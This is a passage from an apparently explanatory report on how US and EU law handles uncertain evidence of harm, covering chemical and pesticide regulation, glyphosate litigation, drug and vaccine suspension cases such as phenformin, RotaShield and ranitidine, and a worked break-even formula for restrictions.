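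Proposition 65 moves the work of estimating risk from the regulator to the seller. There is a good case for this, because the seller usually knows more about what is in the product and how people use it. But warnings cost almost nothing to print. Californians see them in car parks, hotels and restaurants, and can't tell from the wording whether the risk is near the threshold or a thousand times below it. In 2018 a Los Angeles judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn customers about acrylamide, a carcinogen that forms during roasting, because they had not proved that the risk was insignificant. State officials thought the warning unjustified and exempted coffee by regulation the following year.

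### Cut-offs for pesticides in the European Union

The European Union (EU) applies its hazard test when deciding whether to approve a pesticide's active ingredient. Regulation 1107/2009 normally bars approval if the ingredient falls into category 1A or 1B for causing cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, or if it disrupts hormones in a way that may harm people. For cancer, category 1A covers known human carcinogens and category 1B covers presumed ones, usually based on animal evidence. Suspected carcinogens go into category 2, which does not bar approval under the cancer rule. The European Chemicals Agency assesses the evidence, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopts the classification.

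The cut-offs are less rigid than the Delaney Clause. Assessors can disregard tumours that arise through a mechanism specific to rodents. A carcinogen can still gain approval if human exposure is negligible, for instance because growers use it only in closed systems. Some ingredients can stay in use for up to five years if farmers have no other way to control a serious danger to their crops.

Supporters of the cut-offs point out that nobody has good measurements of how much farm workers and their neighbours absorb, so a rule that depends on those figures is likely to be disputed for years. Manufacturers and many toxicologists reply that the cut-offs treat weak and potent carcinogens alike, and may lead growers to use less-studied substitutes. Both points seem right, but the cut-offs also make a great deal depend on the boundary between categories 1B and 2, and how assessors interpret a few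 rodent studies can decide an ingredient's category. An ingredient just below the boundary escapes the ban, though it still has to pass an ordinary risk assessment.

### *Benzene* and the demand for a significant risk

US workplace law took a different course. Benzene, a component of petrol, causes leukaemia in workers who breathe large amounts of it. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Most of its evidence of leukaemia came from exposures well above 10 parts per million, and it did not estimate how many cases the lower limit would prevent. It reasoned that nobody had established a safe level for a carcinogen, so the limit should be as low as industry could feasibly achieve.

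The US Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980, in a case known as *Benzene*. No opinion had a majority, but a four-justice plurality's opinion became the working rule. Before it regulates, OSHA must find that workers face a "significant risk" under existing conditions and that the new limit would reduce it. Justice Stevens gave two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. The plurality left OSHA to decide where the threshold lies within that millionfold range.

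OSHA can meet this test without anything close to scientific certainty, and it may make cautious assumptions that risk overprotecting workers, provided that reputable scientists support them. The plurality's main objection was that OSHA had not estimated the risk at all, because OSHA's reasoning would have justified very expensive rules for any carcinogen at any dose. Justice Marshall, dissenting with three colleagues, replied that scientists cannot yet honestly estimate the risk from some hazards, and that the ruling left workers to bear the burden of that uncertainty.

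Later events gave some support to each side. OSHA estimated the risk and in 1987 issued the same limit of 1 part per million. By its figures, a working lifetime at the old limit would cause dozens of leukaemia deaths for every 1,000 workers, far above Stevens's one in a thousand. So an estimate was possible, and it gave the rule a stronger basis. But the process took nine years. Nicholson and Landrigan calculated in 1989 that workers' exposure above the new limit during those years would eventually cause between 30 and 490 leukaemia deaths.

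The work of estimating risk also grows with the number of hazards. In 1989 OSHA tried to update its exposure limits for 428 substances in one rule. A federal appeals court threw out the whole rule in 1992, largely because the agency had not shown a significant risk for each substance separately. Many US workplace exposure limits still date from the early 1970s.

### *Ethyl* and suggestive evidence

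Four years before *Benzene*, the federal appeals court in Washington let the EPA act on weaker evidence. The agency had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. Everyone agreed that lead was poisonous at high doses and that cars emitted most of the lead in the air, but nobody could identify a person made ill by lead from exhaust alone. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the makers of lead additives argued that the EPA needed proof of actual harm, because the Clean Air Act allowed it to control only additives that "will endanger" public health.

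The court rejected this argument by five votes to four. It reasoned that endangering people means threatening them with harm, so the agency could act before the harm occurred. The agency could rely on suspected relationships between facts and on projections from imperfect data, as long as it explained its reasoning. The court also treated danger as depending on both the probability and the severity of harm, so a less likely harm could justify the same response as a more likely one if it was more severe.

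Later evidence supported the EPA's judgement. A national survey found that the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely tracking the fall in the amount of lead that refiners added to petrol. A survey can't exclude other causes, but the match in timing is strong evidence that petrol had been a major source.

The gap between *Ethyl* and *Benzene* is fairly narrow, though lawyers often treat them as opposites. In each case the agency knew that a substance was harmful at high exposure and had to judge its effects at lower exposure, and neither court asked for a measured rate of harm. The EPA had evidence about the lower range, since many city residents already had worrying levels of lead in their blood and petrol was adding to them. OSHA made no comparable case for workers exposed to benzene at 10 parts per million. The two statutes also had different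 wording.

### Precaution with conditions

In its weak form, the precautionary principle holds that a lack of scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to postpone protective measures. Few people would dispute this version, but it gives regulators little guidance on what to do. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticised stronger versions as self-defeating.

The European Commission's *Communication on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out when officials may act on a hazard before the risk can be determined. They must first identify a potentially harmful effect and evaluate the scientific evidence as fully as they can. If the risk is still too uncertain to determine, they may act, but the measure should be proportionate to the level of protection they want and consistent with what they have done in similar cases. They should also examine the costs and benefits of both acting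 and doing nothing. They must review the measure as new data arrive, and they may make the producer responsible for supplying those data.

*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) shows how much evidence this requires. Farmers added the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed to make animals grow faster. Bacteria in the animals were becoming resistant to it, and to related drugs that doctors wanted to keep for infections that other antibiotics could no longer treat. No one had documented a patient whose treatment failed because of resistance from a farm. Denmark had asked for action, but the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health there. The Council of the EU, where member governments vote on legislation, still withdrew the drug's approval in 1998, and Pfizer, the only producer, sued.

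The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It ruled that authorities may take preventive measures without conclusive proof if the available data adequately support the concern, but not on the basis of a purely hypothetical risk, meaning a scientifically unverified conjecture. In this case, the evidence was resistant bacteria in farm animals and in people, a plausible route from one to the other, and an experiment in which resistance spread between bacteria in the guts of live rats. The Council could depart from its committee's advice if it gave scientific reasons of comparable weight.

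World Trade Organization (WTO) rules add an explicit duty to gather more evidence. The SPS Agreement, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, normally requires countries to base import restrictions on a risk assessment. As an exception, Article 5.7 lets a country impose provisional restrictions based on "available pertinent information" when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The country must then seek the information it needs for a more objective assessment and review the restrictions within a reasonable time. Japan lost a case in 1999 over the tests it required for imported fruit, partly because it had done neither in the four years since the agreement took effect. In a later case over apples, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that uncertainty alone does not justify provisional restrictions. The evidence must be too limited for an adequate risk assessment, so a country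 cannot use the exception merely because it distrusts a large body of research.

Reviews are easy to neglect because a provisional measure does not lapse without one, and another government has to bring a case to challenge it. In 2003 the EU provisionally banned five growth hormones in beef cattle, and the ban is still in force more than 20 years later. The Commission's conditions are also weak because words like "proportionate" leave so much to the official's judgment that two careful regulators could meet every condition and reach opposite decisions on the same evidence.

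### Glyphosate under all three designs

Glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, has gone through most of these systems in the past decade. In March 2015 IARC put it in Group 2A, citing limited evidence that it causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma in people, sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in animals, and strong evidence that it damages DNA and causes oxidative stress. Later that year the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in humans. ECHA declined to classify it as a carcinogen in 2017. The EPA reviewed glyphosate again after IARC's decision and kept its view that it is not likely to cause cancer. Regulators in Canada, Australia and Japan agree, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), a case about Roundup's label.

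Like IARC, the European agencies asked whether glyphosate can cause cancer at all, but they disagreed with IARC about the evidence. The common explanation that IARC assessed the hazard while the others assessed the risk is therefore only partly right. IARC used only publicly available studies, while the regulators also had unpublished reports from manufacturers. The two sides applied different statistical tests to the rodent tumours, and IARC gave more weight to studies of commercial mixtures that contain other ingredients.

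Later research has not resolved the question. A 2018 study of about 54,000 US pesticide applicators found no overall link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A 2019 analysis that pooled this study with earlier ones found a 41% higher rate among the most heavily exposed people. About 2% of Americans develop the disease at some point, so a true increase of that size would mean roughly eight extra cases per 1,000 heavily exposed people. That is well above the one in a thousand that Stevens thought might be significant, though he was counting deaths. But confounding or biased recall in the earlier studies could also explain the higher rate.

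The legal systems reached different results from this evidence. California added glyphosate to its Proposition 65 list in 2017 because of IARC's classification, without making a scientific judgement of its own. In 2023 a federal appeals court blocked the warning, holding that the state could not force companies to print a claim when the scientific evidence for it was so divided. In the EU the cut-off never applied, because ECHA had not put glyphosate in category 1B. Member states did not reach the required majority for or against it in 2023, and the Commission renewed glyphosate's approval for ten years.

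In the United States, people with lymphoma also sued Monsanto, the Roundup maker now owned by Bayer, for failing to warn them. Schachtman argues that IARC's classes lead to such lawsuits without direct evidence that the agent caused anyone's disease. His publisher joined a brief supporting Monsanto in *Durnell*, according to Legal Newsline's *Justices side with Monsanto in Roundup labeling case*. In an earlier case, Edwin Hardeman won $25 million, and in June 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear Monsanto's appeal. By then the federal government had changed its position and told the justices that federal law did not rule out state warnings about chronic risks such as cancer, as Capital Press' *Supreme Court won't review lawsuit over pesticide cancer risk labeling* reports.

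John Durnell had used Roundup for about 20 years before he developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and a Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million. On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court voted seven to two to reverse the Missouri decision upholding the award. Federal pesticide law bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, and Monsanto could not add one without the agency's permission. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion therefore held that a state jury could not penalise the company for omitting the warning. The Court did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer.

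Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, argued in dissent that federal law treats the EPA's approval of a label only as initial evidence that the label complies. She pointed out that the EPA had penalised Monsanto over a Roundup label it approved in 1999, because the product could leak onto users and the label did not mention this risk. She also argued that lawsuits push manufacturers to look for injuries and keep their warnings up to date. The majority replied that the EPA has its own ways to learn about new dangers. Manufacturers must report evidence of harm, anyone can petition the agency to change a label and challenge a refusal in court, and the agency must review each pesticide every 15 years.

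*Durnell* could sharply narrow Bayer's liability in tens of thousands of pending cases, according to experts cited in KCUR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man in fight over Roundup* (2026). The National Law Review's *SCOTUS* interprets the ruling as applying at least where the EPA has actively evaluated the risk in question. States can still ban a pesticide outright, but a cancer warning on its label now depends on the EPA. If the agency's view of glyphosate is a false negative, a failure to act against something harmful, the agency itself will have to correct it. Its record is not entirely reassuring. In 2022 a federal appeals court vacated the EPA's most recent decision on glyphosate and human health because the agency's reasoning about cancer had departed from its own guidelines. The EPA also took about 30 years to revise its estimate for ethylene oxide.

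### The minimum evidence for action

Despite these disagreements, all these laws require some scientific observation that the agent can cause the harm, or data that give strong grounds for believing it can. The Delaney Clause and Proposition 65 require appropriate or valid testing, the EU cut-offs require a formal classification, and *Pfizer* requires data that adequately support the concern. A theory of how something might be dangerous would not be enough under any of them without supporting observations.

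None of them requires a measured rate of harm in people, or even an identified victim. The EPA restricted lead in petrol and the EU banned virginiamycin without one. For chemicals, this was partly necessary because human studies were often lacking. Thomas reports that only 35% of the roughly 80 agents IARC had evaluated by 1973 had human epidemiological studies, while almost all had animal studies.

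The laws differ mainly in how they treat exposure. Under the Delaney Clause, eating any amount of the additive counts as enough exposure. Proposition 65 and the EU cut-offs make exceptions for very low exposure, and *Ethyl* and *Pfizer* required a plausible account of how the harm would reach people. Only *Benzene* requires the agency to show that the risk is significant before it acts, though the agency can rely on a cautious estimate that reputable scientists support.

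## How drugs are suspended while their harm is still being counted

Suspending a medicine can leave some patients worse off, a difficulty that mostly does not arise with food dyes and weedkillers. Trials before approval are usually too small to reveal a rare dangerous reaction, so it tends to appear only after the drug is on sale and patients are taking it. The ordinary procedure for withdrawing an approval can take many months, and the company may keep selling the drug in the meantime. The United States and the European Union have therefore given officials emergency powers to stop sales first and complete the inquiry later.

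### The "imminent hazard" power in the United States

Congress created the US power to suspend drugs in 1962, and it is now in section 355(e) of Title 21 of the US Code. FDA's *Federal Defendants' Supplemental Brief* (2026), filed in Louisiana's lawsuit over the rules for dispensing an abortion drug, explains how the power works.

The Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend a drug's approval immediately, without a hearing, after finding that the drug presents "an imminent hazard to the public health". The Secretary must then promptly notify the manufacturer and offer it an expedited hearing on whether to withdraw the approval permanently. The law sets no expiry date for a suspension. The FDA commissioner exercises most of the Secretary's other powers over drugs, but Congress barred the Secretary from delegating this one. Under federal regulations, a suspension also applies to generic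 copies of the drug.

The government can withdraw the approval permanently if new clinical experience, taken together with the older evidence, means that the drug "is not shown to be safe". It does not have to prove that the drug is unsafe.

The FDA has no other interim order, and its other formal powers are slow if the company resists. To change a label, the agency gives the company 30 days to respond and may spend another 30 in discussions. It then has 15 days to issue an order, which the company has 15 days to carry out. To tighten the rules on prescribing or dispensing, it can allow the company 120 days to propose changes and take up to 180 more to act on them. In practice, it often warns doctors and asks the company to withdraw the drug. Companies have good reason to agree. Morgan Lewis' *Vaccine Suspension* (2025), a commentary from a law firm that advises drug makers, points out that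 the threat of suspension gives the agency a great deal of leverage.

This may be partly why the formal power has been used so little. The James Lind Library's *The trials and tribulations of the University Group Diabetes Program* describes phenformin as the first and only drug to leave the market under it.

### Phenformin in 1977

Phenformin lowered blood sugar in adults whose diabetes did not yet require insulin, which let them eat more freely and put off injections. It could also cause lactic acidosis, an often fatal buildup of lactic acid in the blood. The investigators in the University Group Diabetes Program, a large American trial of diabetes treatments, stopped giving phenformin before the trial ended because of its ill effects.

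Judge Corcoran described the events leading to phenformin's suspension in *Forsham v. Califano* (1977). In October 1976 an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended taking the drug off the market. In April 1977 the Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitioned Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, to declare it an imminent hazard, a power his office then held. The FDA's Bureau of Drugs began ordinary withdrawal proceedings on 6 May, and the agency held a public hearing on the petition a week later. Califano suspended the drug's approvals on 25 July.

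The statute does not define an imminent hazard, so Califano listed five things he had considered:

1. how severe the harm could be while the ordinary proceedings ran their course
2. how likely the drug was to cause that harm in the meantime
3. the risk to current patients of losing the drug suddenly, given the other treatments available and what it would take to switch
4. how likely the ordinary proceedings were to end in withdrawal anyway
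5. whether there was some other way to protect the public

Most of these factors concern how long the proceedings would take. A drug that kills slowly could be an imminent hazard if the hearings would take long enough. The company's plans also matter, since a much deadlier drug might not qualify if its maker was about to withdraw it.

The Bureau of Drugs supplied estimates for the first two criteria. It drew on information from the manufacturers, research in other countries, studies at university medical centres and reports from individual hospitals. It put the rate of lactic acidosis at between 0.25 and 4 cases per 1,000 users a year. About half of the patients died, which gives between 0.125 and 2 deaths per 1,000 users a year. The Bureau expected four to 60 deaths a month across the country, which fits these rates if somewhere between 360,000 and 385,000 people were taking the drug. Ordinary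 proceedings could last another six to 12 months, and the Bureau projected between 10 and 700 deaths in that time. (Four deaths a month for six months would make 24, so the figure of 10 must rest on some further assumption, which Corcoran does not explain.)

Califano did not know the rate of harm, but he had a range of estimates whose top was 16 times its bottom. The width of the range made little difference to his decision, because even the lowest estimate was about five times the death rate of other widely used drugs that sometimes kill patients who take them properly. The highest was about 80 times that rate. His choice would have been much harder if the range had run from well below the death rate of those drugs to well above it.

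Califano also had evidence that did not depend on the Bureau's calculations. Norway and Canada had already ended sales after seeing cases of their own, doctors in four other countries had reported more cases, and diabetes clinics in several major US hospitals had stopped using the drug. The manufacturers replied that they had strengthened the label in January 1977 and that this would reduce the number of cases. Califano thought the new label would not reduce use quickly enough.

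The order let general sales continue for 90 days, until 23 October, so that patients could move to other treatments. After that, a small number for whom the benefits outweighed the risks could still get phenformin through a limited distribution scheme. At the Bureau's rates, between 12 and 180 people would die during the 90 days if use stayed level. That is hard to reconcile with an emergency, but abruptly stopping treatment for hundreds of thousands of diabetics would also have been dangerous.

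### Why the court let the suspension stand

Seven diabetes specialists and six of their patients sued to block the order. They argued that Congress had meant the power for a genuine crisis, citing a Senate report that used the phrase "the exceptional case of an emergency". They pointed out that much of the data was years old, so it was unclear why the matter had suddenly become urgent. They also objected to the 90-day delay and the distribution scheme, since the statute provides for suspending approval immediately and mentions neither.

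Corcoran refused an injunction. He took his reading of "imminent hazard" from pesticide cases, in which courts had required only a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the time the proceedings could realistically be expected to take. Old data could support the finding because the FDA said it had worked out the size of the risk only after re-examining them that summer. Respectable scientists disagreed about phenformin, but that did not make the Secretary's choice arbitrary, and the Secretary did not have to deal with every equally dangerous drug at the same time. The statute says that the Secretary "may" suspend immediately, and Corcoran thought this allowed a delay for an orderly withdrawal.

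The harm to patients who would lose the drug gave the judge "the greatest concern", but he weighed it against the possible deaths and let the suspension go ahead. He assumed, without deciding, that the Bureau's projection was valid, and noted that the suspension would arguably be arbitrary if the doctors later showed that the projection had no foundation. He also denied the government's request for a final judgment in its favour, because important facts were still in dispute.

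The ordinary proceedings ended in November 1978, when the FDA withdrew phenformin's approval. That was almost 16 months after Califano's order, longer than the six to 12 months he had allowed for. Reports from Sweden also support his decision. Doctors there reported 51 cases of lactic acidosis that phenformin or its close relative metformin had probably or possibly caused, and all but one involved phenformin. Some of the imbalance arose because Swedish doctors had used phenformin more heavily in the earlier years, but reports of lactic acidosis and deaths were still more common for phenformin after investigators adjusted for use.

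### Phenylbutazone and the refusal to suspend

The Health Research Group tried the same approach in December 1983 with two related arthritis drugs, phenylbutazone and oxyphenbutazone. Both could cause aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells, and agranulocytosis, a severe drop in the white cells that fight infection. The group estimated 25.3 deaths from these disorders per million users.

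Margaret Heckler, by then the Secretary, refused in August 1984. Her reasoning appears in *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler*, a report in the Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter. The FDA had taken the English study the petitioners used, adjusted it for the make-up of the US population, and estimated 16 deaths per million users. Heckler compared this with the benchmarks her department had used for phenformin. Penicillin kills about 20 people per million through severe allergic reactions, and contraceptive pills kill 10 to 30 per million a year through blood clots. Phenylbutazone fell within that range, so she asked for stronger labels instead.

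Heckler gave phenformin's death rate as 60 to 1,000 per million users. The rate in Corcoran's opinion works out at 125 to 2,000 per million a year, about twice as high at both ends. The newsletter does not explain the difference. Heckler's figures may cover six months of use, the shorter estimate of how long the ordinary proceedings would take, or somebody may have halved the number of cases to get deaths and then halved it again. Corcoran's figures work better as an annual rate because they fit the rest of the 1977 calculation. If phenformin was five to 80 times as deadly as comparable drugs, both ends of the 125 to 2,000 range imply that those drugs caused 25 deaths per million, close to the figures for penicillin and the pill. The discrepancy does not affect Heckler's comparison, since 16 is well below both 60 and 125.

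Her comparison has other weaknesses. A drug can be no deadlier than penicillin and still not be worth taking if a safer one relieves the same pain. The FDA compared the two drugs with 12 others of their type and found that they ranked relatively high for fatal reactions overall, though not clearly apart from the rest. The figure of 16 also covers only two blood disorders, so it would not have included the death of Willard Baisley in February 1985 from toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction that destroys the skin. His widow's lawyers attributed the reaction to phenylbutazone, and two companies paid about $800,000 to settle her claim.

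According to the Pink Sheet, Ciba-Geigy withdrew oxyphenbutazone in July 1985 and restricted phenylbutazone to last-resort treatment of four severe forms of arthritis. The petitioners got much of what they asked for within a year of being refused, without a finding of imminent hazard. A later Secretary, Otis Bowen, refused to use the power against another arthritis drug, Feldene, which the same group blamed for stomach and bowel bleeding in older patients. His officials thought the research did not support the claim of unreasonable risk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986).

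### The urgent procedure in the European Union

Any national government in the EU can suspend a medicine on its own territory when urgent action is necessary to protect public health, under Article 107i of *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001). The government must give its reasons to the European Commission, the European Medicines Agency and the other member states by the next working day. The suspension can last until the EU reaches a definitive decision.

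A government that is considering suspending a medicine because of safety data must also start an EU-wide review, unless the medicine is authorised in only one country. The Commission can start one too. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions and answers*, a company can neither start a review nor keep its product out of one. But a company triggers a review if it tells a government that it has stopped selling a medicine for safety reasons, which makes it harder to withdraw a product quietly in one country and keep selling it in another.

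The review has several stages, each with a deadline:

1. The Agency checks whether the concern extends to other products with the same ingredient or in the same class, and publishes the evidence. Companies, doctors and the public have at most 20 days to send in data.
2. Within 60 days, the Agency's safety committee, known as PRAC, makes a recommendation. It can recommend anything from no action to revocation, including a new study that the company must pay for. It has to take the medicine's benefits into account.
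3. Within another 30 days, a second committee takes a position on that recommendation. If national authorities licensed all the products, their representatives do this. If any product has an EU-wide licence, the Agency's main medicines committee does it.
4. If the national representatives all agree, their governments carry out the decision. If they disagree, or if the main medicines committee was involved, the Commission issues a binding decision.

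The committees can shorten these periods in urgent cases. During the review, the Commission can ask governments to take temporary measures, and it can impose them itself on products with an EU-wide licence. The main difference from the American power is that the European review has a timetable. A US Secretary who suspends a drug must offer a hearing but has no deadline for reaching a conclusion.

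### Metamizole in 2024

The urgent procedure can also end with the medicine still on sale, as it did for metamizole. Europeans have used this painkiller since the 1920s, and it too can cause agranulocytosis. Finland had recently strengthened its precautions for the drug, but doctors kept reporting cases, and the company withdrew the only Finnish product. On 13 June 2024 the Finnish medicines agency asked for an urgent review.

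The European Medicines Agency's *Metamizole-containing medicinal products* reports that PRAC concluded on 5 September, after 84 days, that the benefits still outweighed the risks. PRAC recommended stronger warnings, so that patients with a fever or sore throat would stop taking the drug and have a blood test at once, and it ruled out the drug for people at higher risk. It also dropped the advice to monitor patients' blood routinely, because it had found no evidence that this caught cases early. A majority of the national representatives backed PRAC, and the Commission made the decision binding on 22 November, a little over five months after the review began.

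After a century of use, the rate of harm was still in dispute. Some product leaflets list agranulocytosis as rare, some as very rare, and others as of unknown frequency. An international study in 1986 estimated about one extra case per million people who took the drug in a given week. In 2002, Hedenmalm and Spigset used Swedish reports and sales data to estimate about one case per 1,400 prescriptions. The units differ, but for a prescription lasting a week or two, the second estimate is still hundreds of times higher.

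Estimates of the risk vary so widely that regulators have reached opposite conclusions. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015), in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, trace metamizole's history from the first recorded death in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974. Sweden brought it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, while other countries kept it with new labels. Some of this disagreement may be reasonable, because the rate of the reaction may differ between populations and the alternatives differ in price. But it also suggests that when estimates range from trivial to alarming, the decision depends largely on which regulator makes it.

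### The evidence behind most withdrawals

Phenformin and metamizole are individual cases, and regulators had unusually full files on both. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, examined the evidence on which withdrawals are generally based. They searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, medical databases and reference books for products that companies or regulators had withdrawn since 1950. They excluded herbal and non-prescription products and products that companies had dropped for purely commercial reasons. For each of the remaining 462 products, they graded the best evidence available before it was first withdrawn in any country.

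| Best evidence before the first withdrawal | Products | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews | 6 | 1.3% |
| Randomised trials | 27 | 5.8% |
| Cohort and other non-randomised follow-up studies | 43 | 9.3% |
| "Case reports" | 330 | 71.4% |
| Reasoning from mechanism | 56 | 12.1% |

They also report that 49 withdrawals, or 11%, relied on animal studies. Fewer than one in five withdrawals were supported by a study that followed groups of patients forward in time or by stronger evidence.

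The label "case reports" is slightly misleading because the grading scale puts case-control studies at the same level. Unlike case reports, these have a comparison group, since they compare the past exposure of people with and without the disease. Some of the 330 products may therefore have had better evidence than the label suggests, but probably not many. In their 2015 study of 95 drugs that companies or regulators had withdrawn over deaths, Onakpoya and colleagues found 79 withdrawals based on case reports and three based on case-control studies.

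Reliance on case reports seems to have fallen. They were the best evidence for 85% of the withdrawn products launched in the 1950s, 64% of those from the 1990s and 35% of those from 2000 to 2008. The last figure is nine products out of 26, so it is not very precise. It also covers only drugs withdrawn within about 13 years of launch, since the survey found no withdrawals after 2013, and these may differ from drugs withdrawn after decades.

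The median time from the first published report of an adverse reaction to a drug's first withdrawal was six years, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. Over the decades, reports began to appear sooner after launch, but Onakpoya and colleagues found no matching improvement in how soon withdrawal followed. When the reaction was death, 31 of 81 drugs left the market within a year of the first report, while 38 took more than two years. Onakpoya and colleagues conclude that earlier suspension could have prevented some deaths. This is very likely true, but they studied only drugs that were eventually withdrawn, and a regulator reading the first report does not know whether the drug will be one of them.

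Countries also disagreed about which drugs to withdraw. Of the 462 products, 179 were withdrawn in only one country and 43 worldwide. Many governments that did not ban a drug banned elsewhere had either not noticed the danger, weighed it differently or thought the first government was mistaken. The survey does not distinguish between these explanations, so it gives no rate of false positives.

Nobody else seems to have a good figure for that rate, partly because researchers rarely check. Onakpoya and colleagues cite a study of 63 suspected reactions that medical journals published as case reports in 1997. Researchers never examined 52 in detail, and controlled data supported the suspicion in only three. In a few cases, the figures after a withdrawal were informative. Asthma deaths in New Zealand fell markedly after fenoterol, an inhaled drug, left the market. Cases of a muscle and blood disease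 also fell markedly after sellers withdrew the supplement L-tryptophan in 1989.

### RotaShield: reports first, the rate later

One of the best-measured cases is RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children. The FDA licensed it in August 1998. In the trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants and one of about 4,600 in the comparison groups developed intussusception, in which one section of the bowel slides inside the next and can block it. The difference could easily have been due to chance.

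By July 1999 the US reporting system for vaccine reactions had received 15 reports of intussusception in infants given RotaShield. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and 14 to 16 infants would be expected to develop the condition by coincidence in the week after a dose. But reporting systems usually miss most cases, so a count that matched the expected number suggested that more infants were falling ill than coincidence would explain. The timing was also suspicious, because 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to postpone using the vaccine while it investigated. The manufacturer stopped distributing RotaShield and withdrew it that October, without any formal suspension of its licence.

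CDC investigators then compared 429 infants with intussusception to 1,763 without it. Three to 14 days after the first dose, infants had about 22 times the usual risk. The investigators estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated, and later reviewers settled on roughly one in 10,000. The reports behind the pause had therefore pointed to a real hazard.

Withdrawing RotaShield may not have been the right response. Rotavirus killed only a few dozen American children a year, but more than 400,000 worldwide, mostly in poor countries. For a child there, a one in 10,000 chance of a treatable bowel obstruction could well have been worth accepting. Health ministries were reluctant to adopt a vaccine that the United States had given up, and a replacement did not reach the American market until 2006. The makers of the next two vaccines each had to test theirs on more than 60,000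 infants to look for a risk as small as RotaShield's.

The FDA moved faster against Ixchiq, a vaccine against the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya. After reports of an illness resembling chikungunya, some in fairly healthy people under 65, the agency approved a label change. A few weeks later, on 22 August 2025, it suspended the licence. According to Morgan Lewis, this was one day after the manufacturer gave no sign that it would voluntarily halt distribution. Vaccine licences come under a different statute from drug approvals, so the decision did not have to go to the Secretary. To suspend the licence, Vinayak Prasad, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, needed only a reasonable belief that the vaccine was unsafe for some intended use and therefore a danger to health. The agency said it would also seek to end the approval permanently.

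### Ranitidine: a contaminant first, the cohorts later

The concern about ranitidine, the heartburn drug sold as Zantac, began with laboratory tests, not sick patients. In 2019 an American online pharmacy, Valisure, told the FDA it had found very large amounts of NDMA in ranitidine tablets. NDMA causes cancer in many animal species, and IARC puts it in Group 2A. The FDA objected that Valisure's test heated the samples and so created much of the NDMA it measured. The agency's own test, run at a lower temperature, found far less, though some tablets still exceeded the acceptable limit of 96 nanograms a day. The FDA then found that NDMA builds up in stored tablets, especially in warm conditions.

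In April 2020 the FDA asked every manufacturer to withdraw ranitidine rather than formally suspending the drug. It now cites this request as an example of the informal measures it often prefers. European regulators recommended a formal suspension that month, through a slower procedure than the one for urgent cases, and set out what companies would have to show to have the suspension lifted.

Regulators could again roughly estimate the risk. The FDA set its limit so that taking 96 nanograms every day for 70 years would add no more than about one cancer per 100,000 people. If risk rises in proportion to the total dose, taking ten times the limit for seven years would add the same risk. That risk is small for any one patient, but many millions of people took ranitidine. Other heartburn drugs, such as famotidine, worked about as well without the contaminant, so patients lost little when ranitidine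 left the market.

Later studies of patients have mostly been reassuring. A 2023 study by You and colleagues compared cancer rates in about 1.2 million people in several countries who had taken either ranitidine or a similar drug. The rate was 4% higher with ranitidine (95% confidence interval from 3% lower to 12% higher), so the difference may well be due to chance. Studies in Denmark, Japan and South Korea also found no clear increase, although one in Taiwan found somewhat higher rates of liver cancer and a few other cancers.

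These results make a large cancer risk unlikely, but they can't show that the FDA was wrong to act. A study that can't exclude a 12% increase is far too imprecise to detect one extra cancer in 100,000 people, the size of risk the agency's limit was meant to prevent. Most of the patients were also followed for far less than IARC's 30 years or so.

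## How to decide when the rate is known only within a wide range

The wide range of estimates hardly mattered in the decision on phenformin, but it divided regulators over metamizole. To tell these situations apart, a regulator needs to know the break-even rate, which is the rate of harm above which a restriction does more good than harm. A regulator can estimate it before anyone has measured the actual rate.

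### The break-even rate

Suppose N people use a product each year. If the hazard is real, a fraction r of them suffer the harm, and each case causes a loss L. A restriction would prevent a share e of the cases. The regulator thinks there is a probability p that the hazard is real at all. The expected harm prevented each year is then

p × r × N × e × L

The restriction also has a yearly cost, C, in the same units as L. At the break-even rate, r*, the harm prevented equals the cost:

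r* = C / (p × e × N × L)

Take an invented drug with 100,000 users a year. Doctors have reported a fatal reaction, and the regulator thinks there is an even chance that the drug causes it (p = 0.5). Suspending the drug would prevent 80% of these deaths (e = 0.8), because some patients would go on using old stock. It would also cost 10 lives a year, because some patients would do worse on other treatments. With L equal to one death,

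r* = 10 / (0.5 × 0.8 × 100,000 × 1) = 0.00025

or 0.25 deaths per 1,000 users. At that rate a dangerous drug would kill 25 people a year and the suspension would save 20 of them. The even chance that the drug is harmless reduces the expected saving to 10, which equals the cost.

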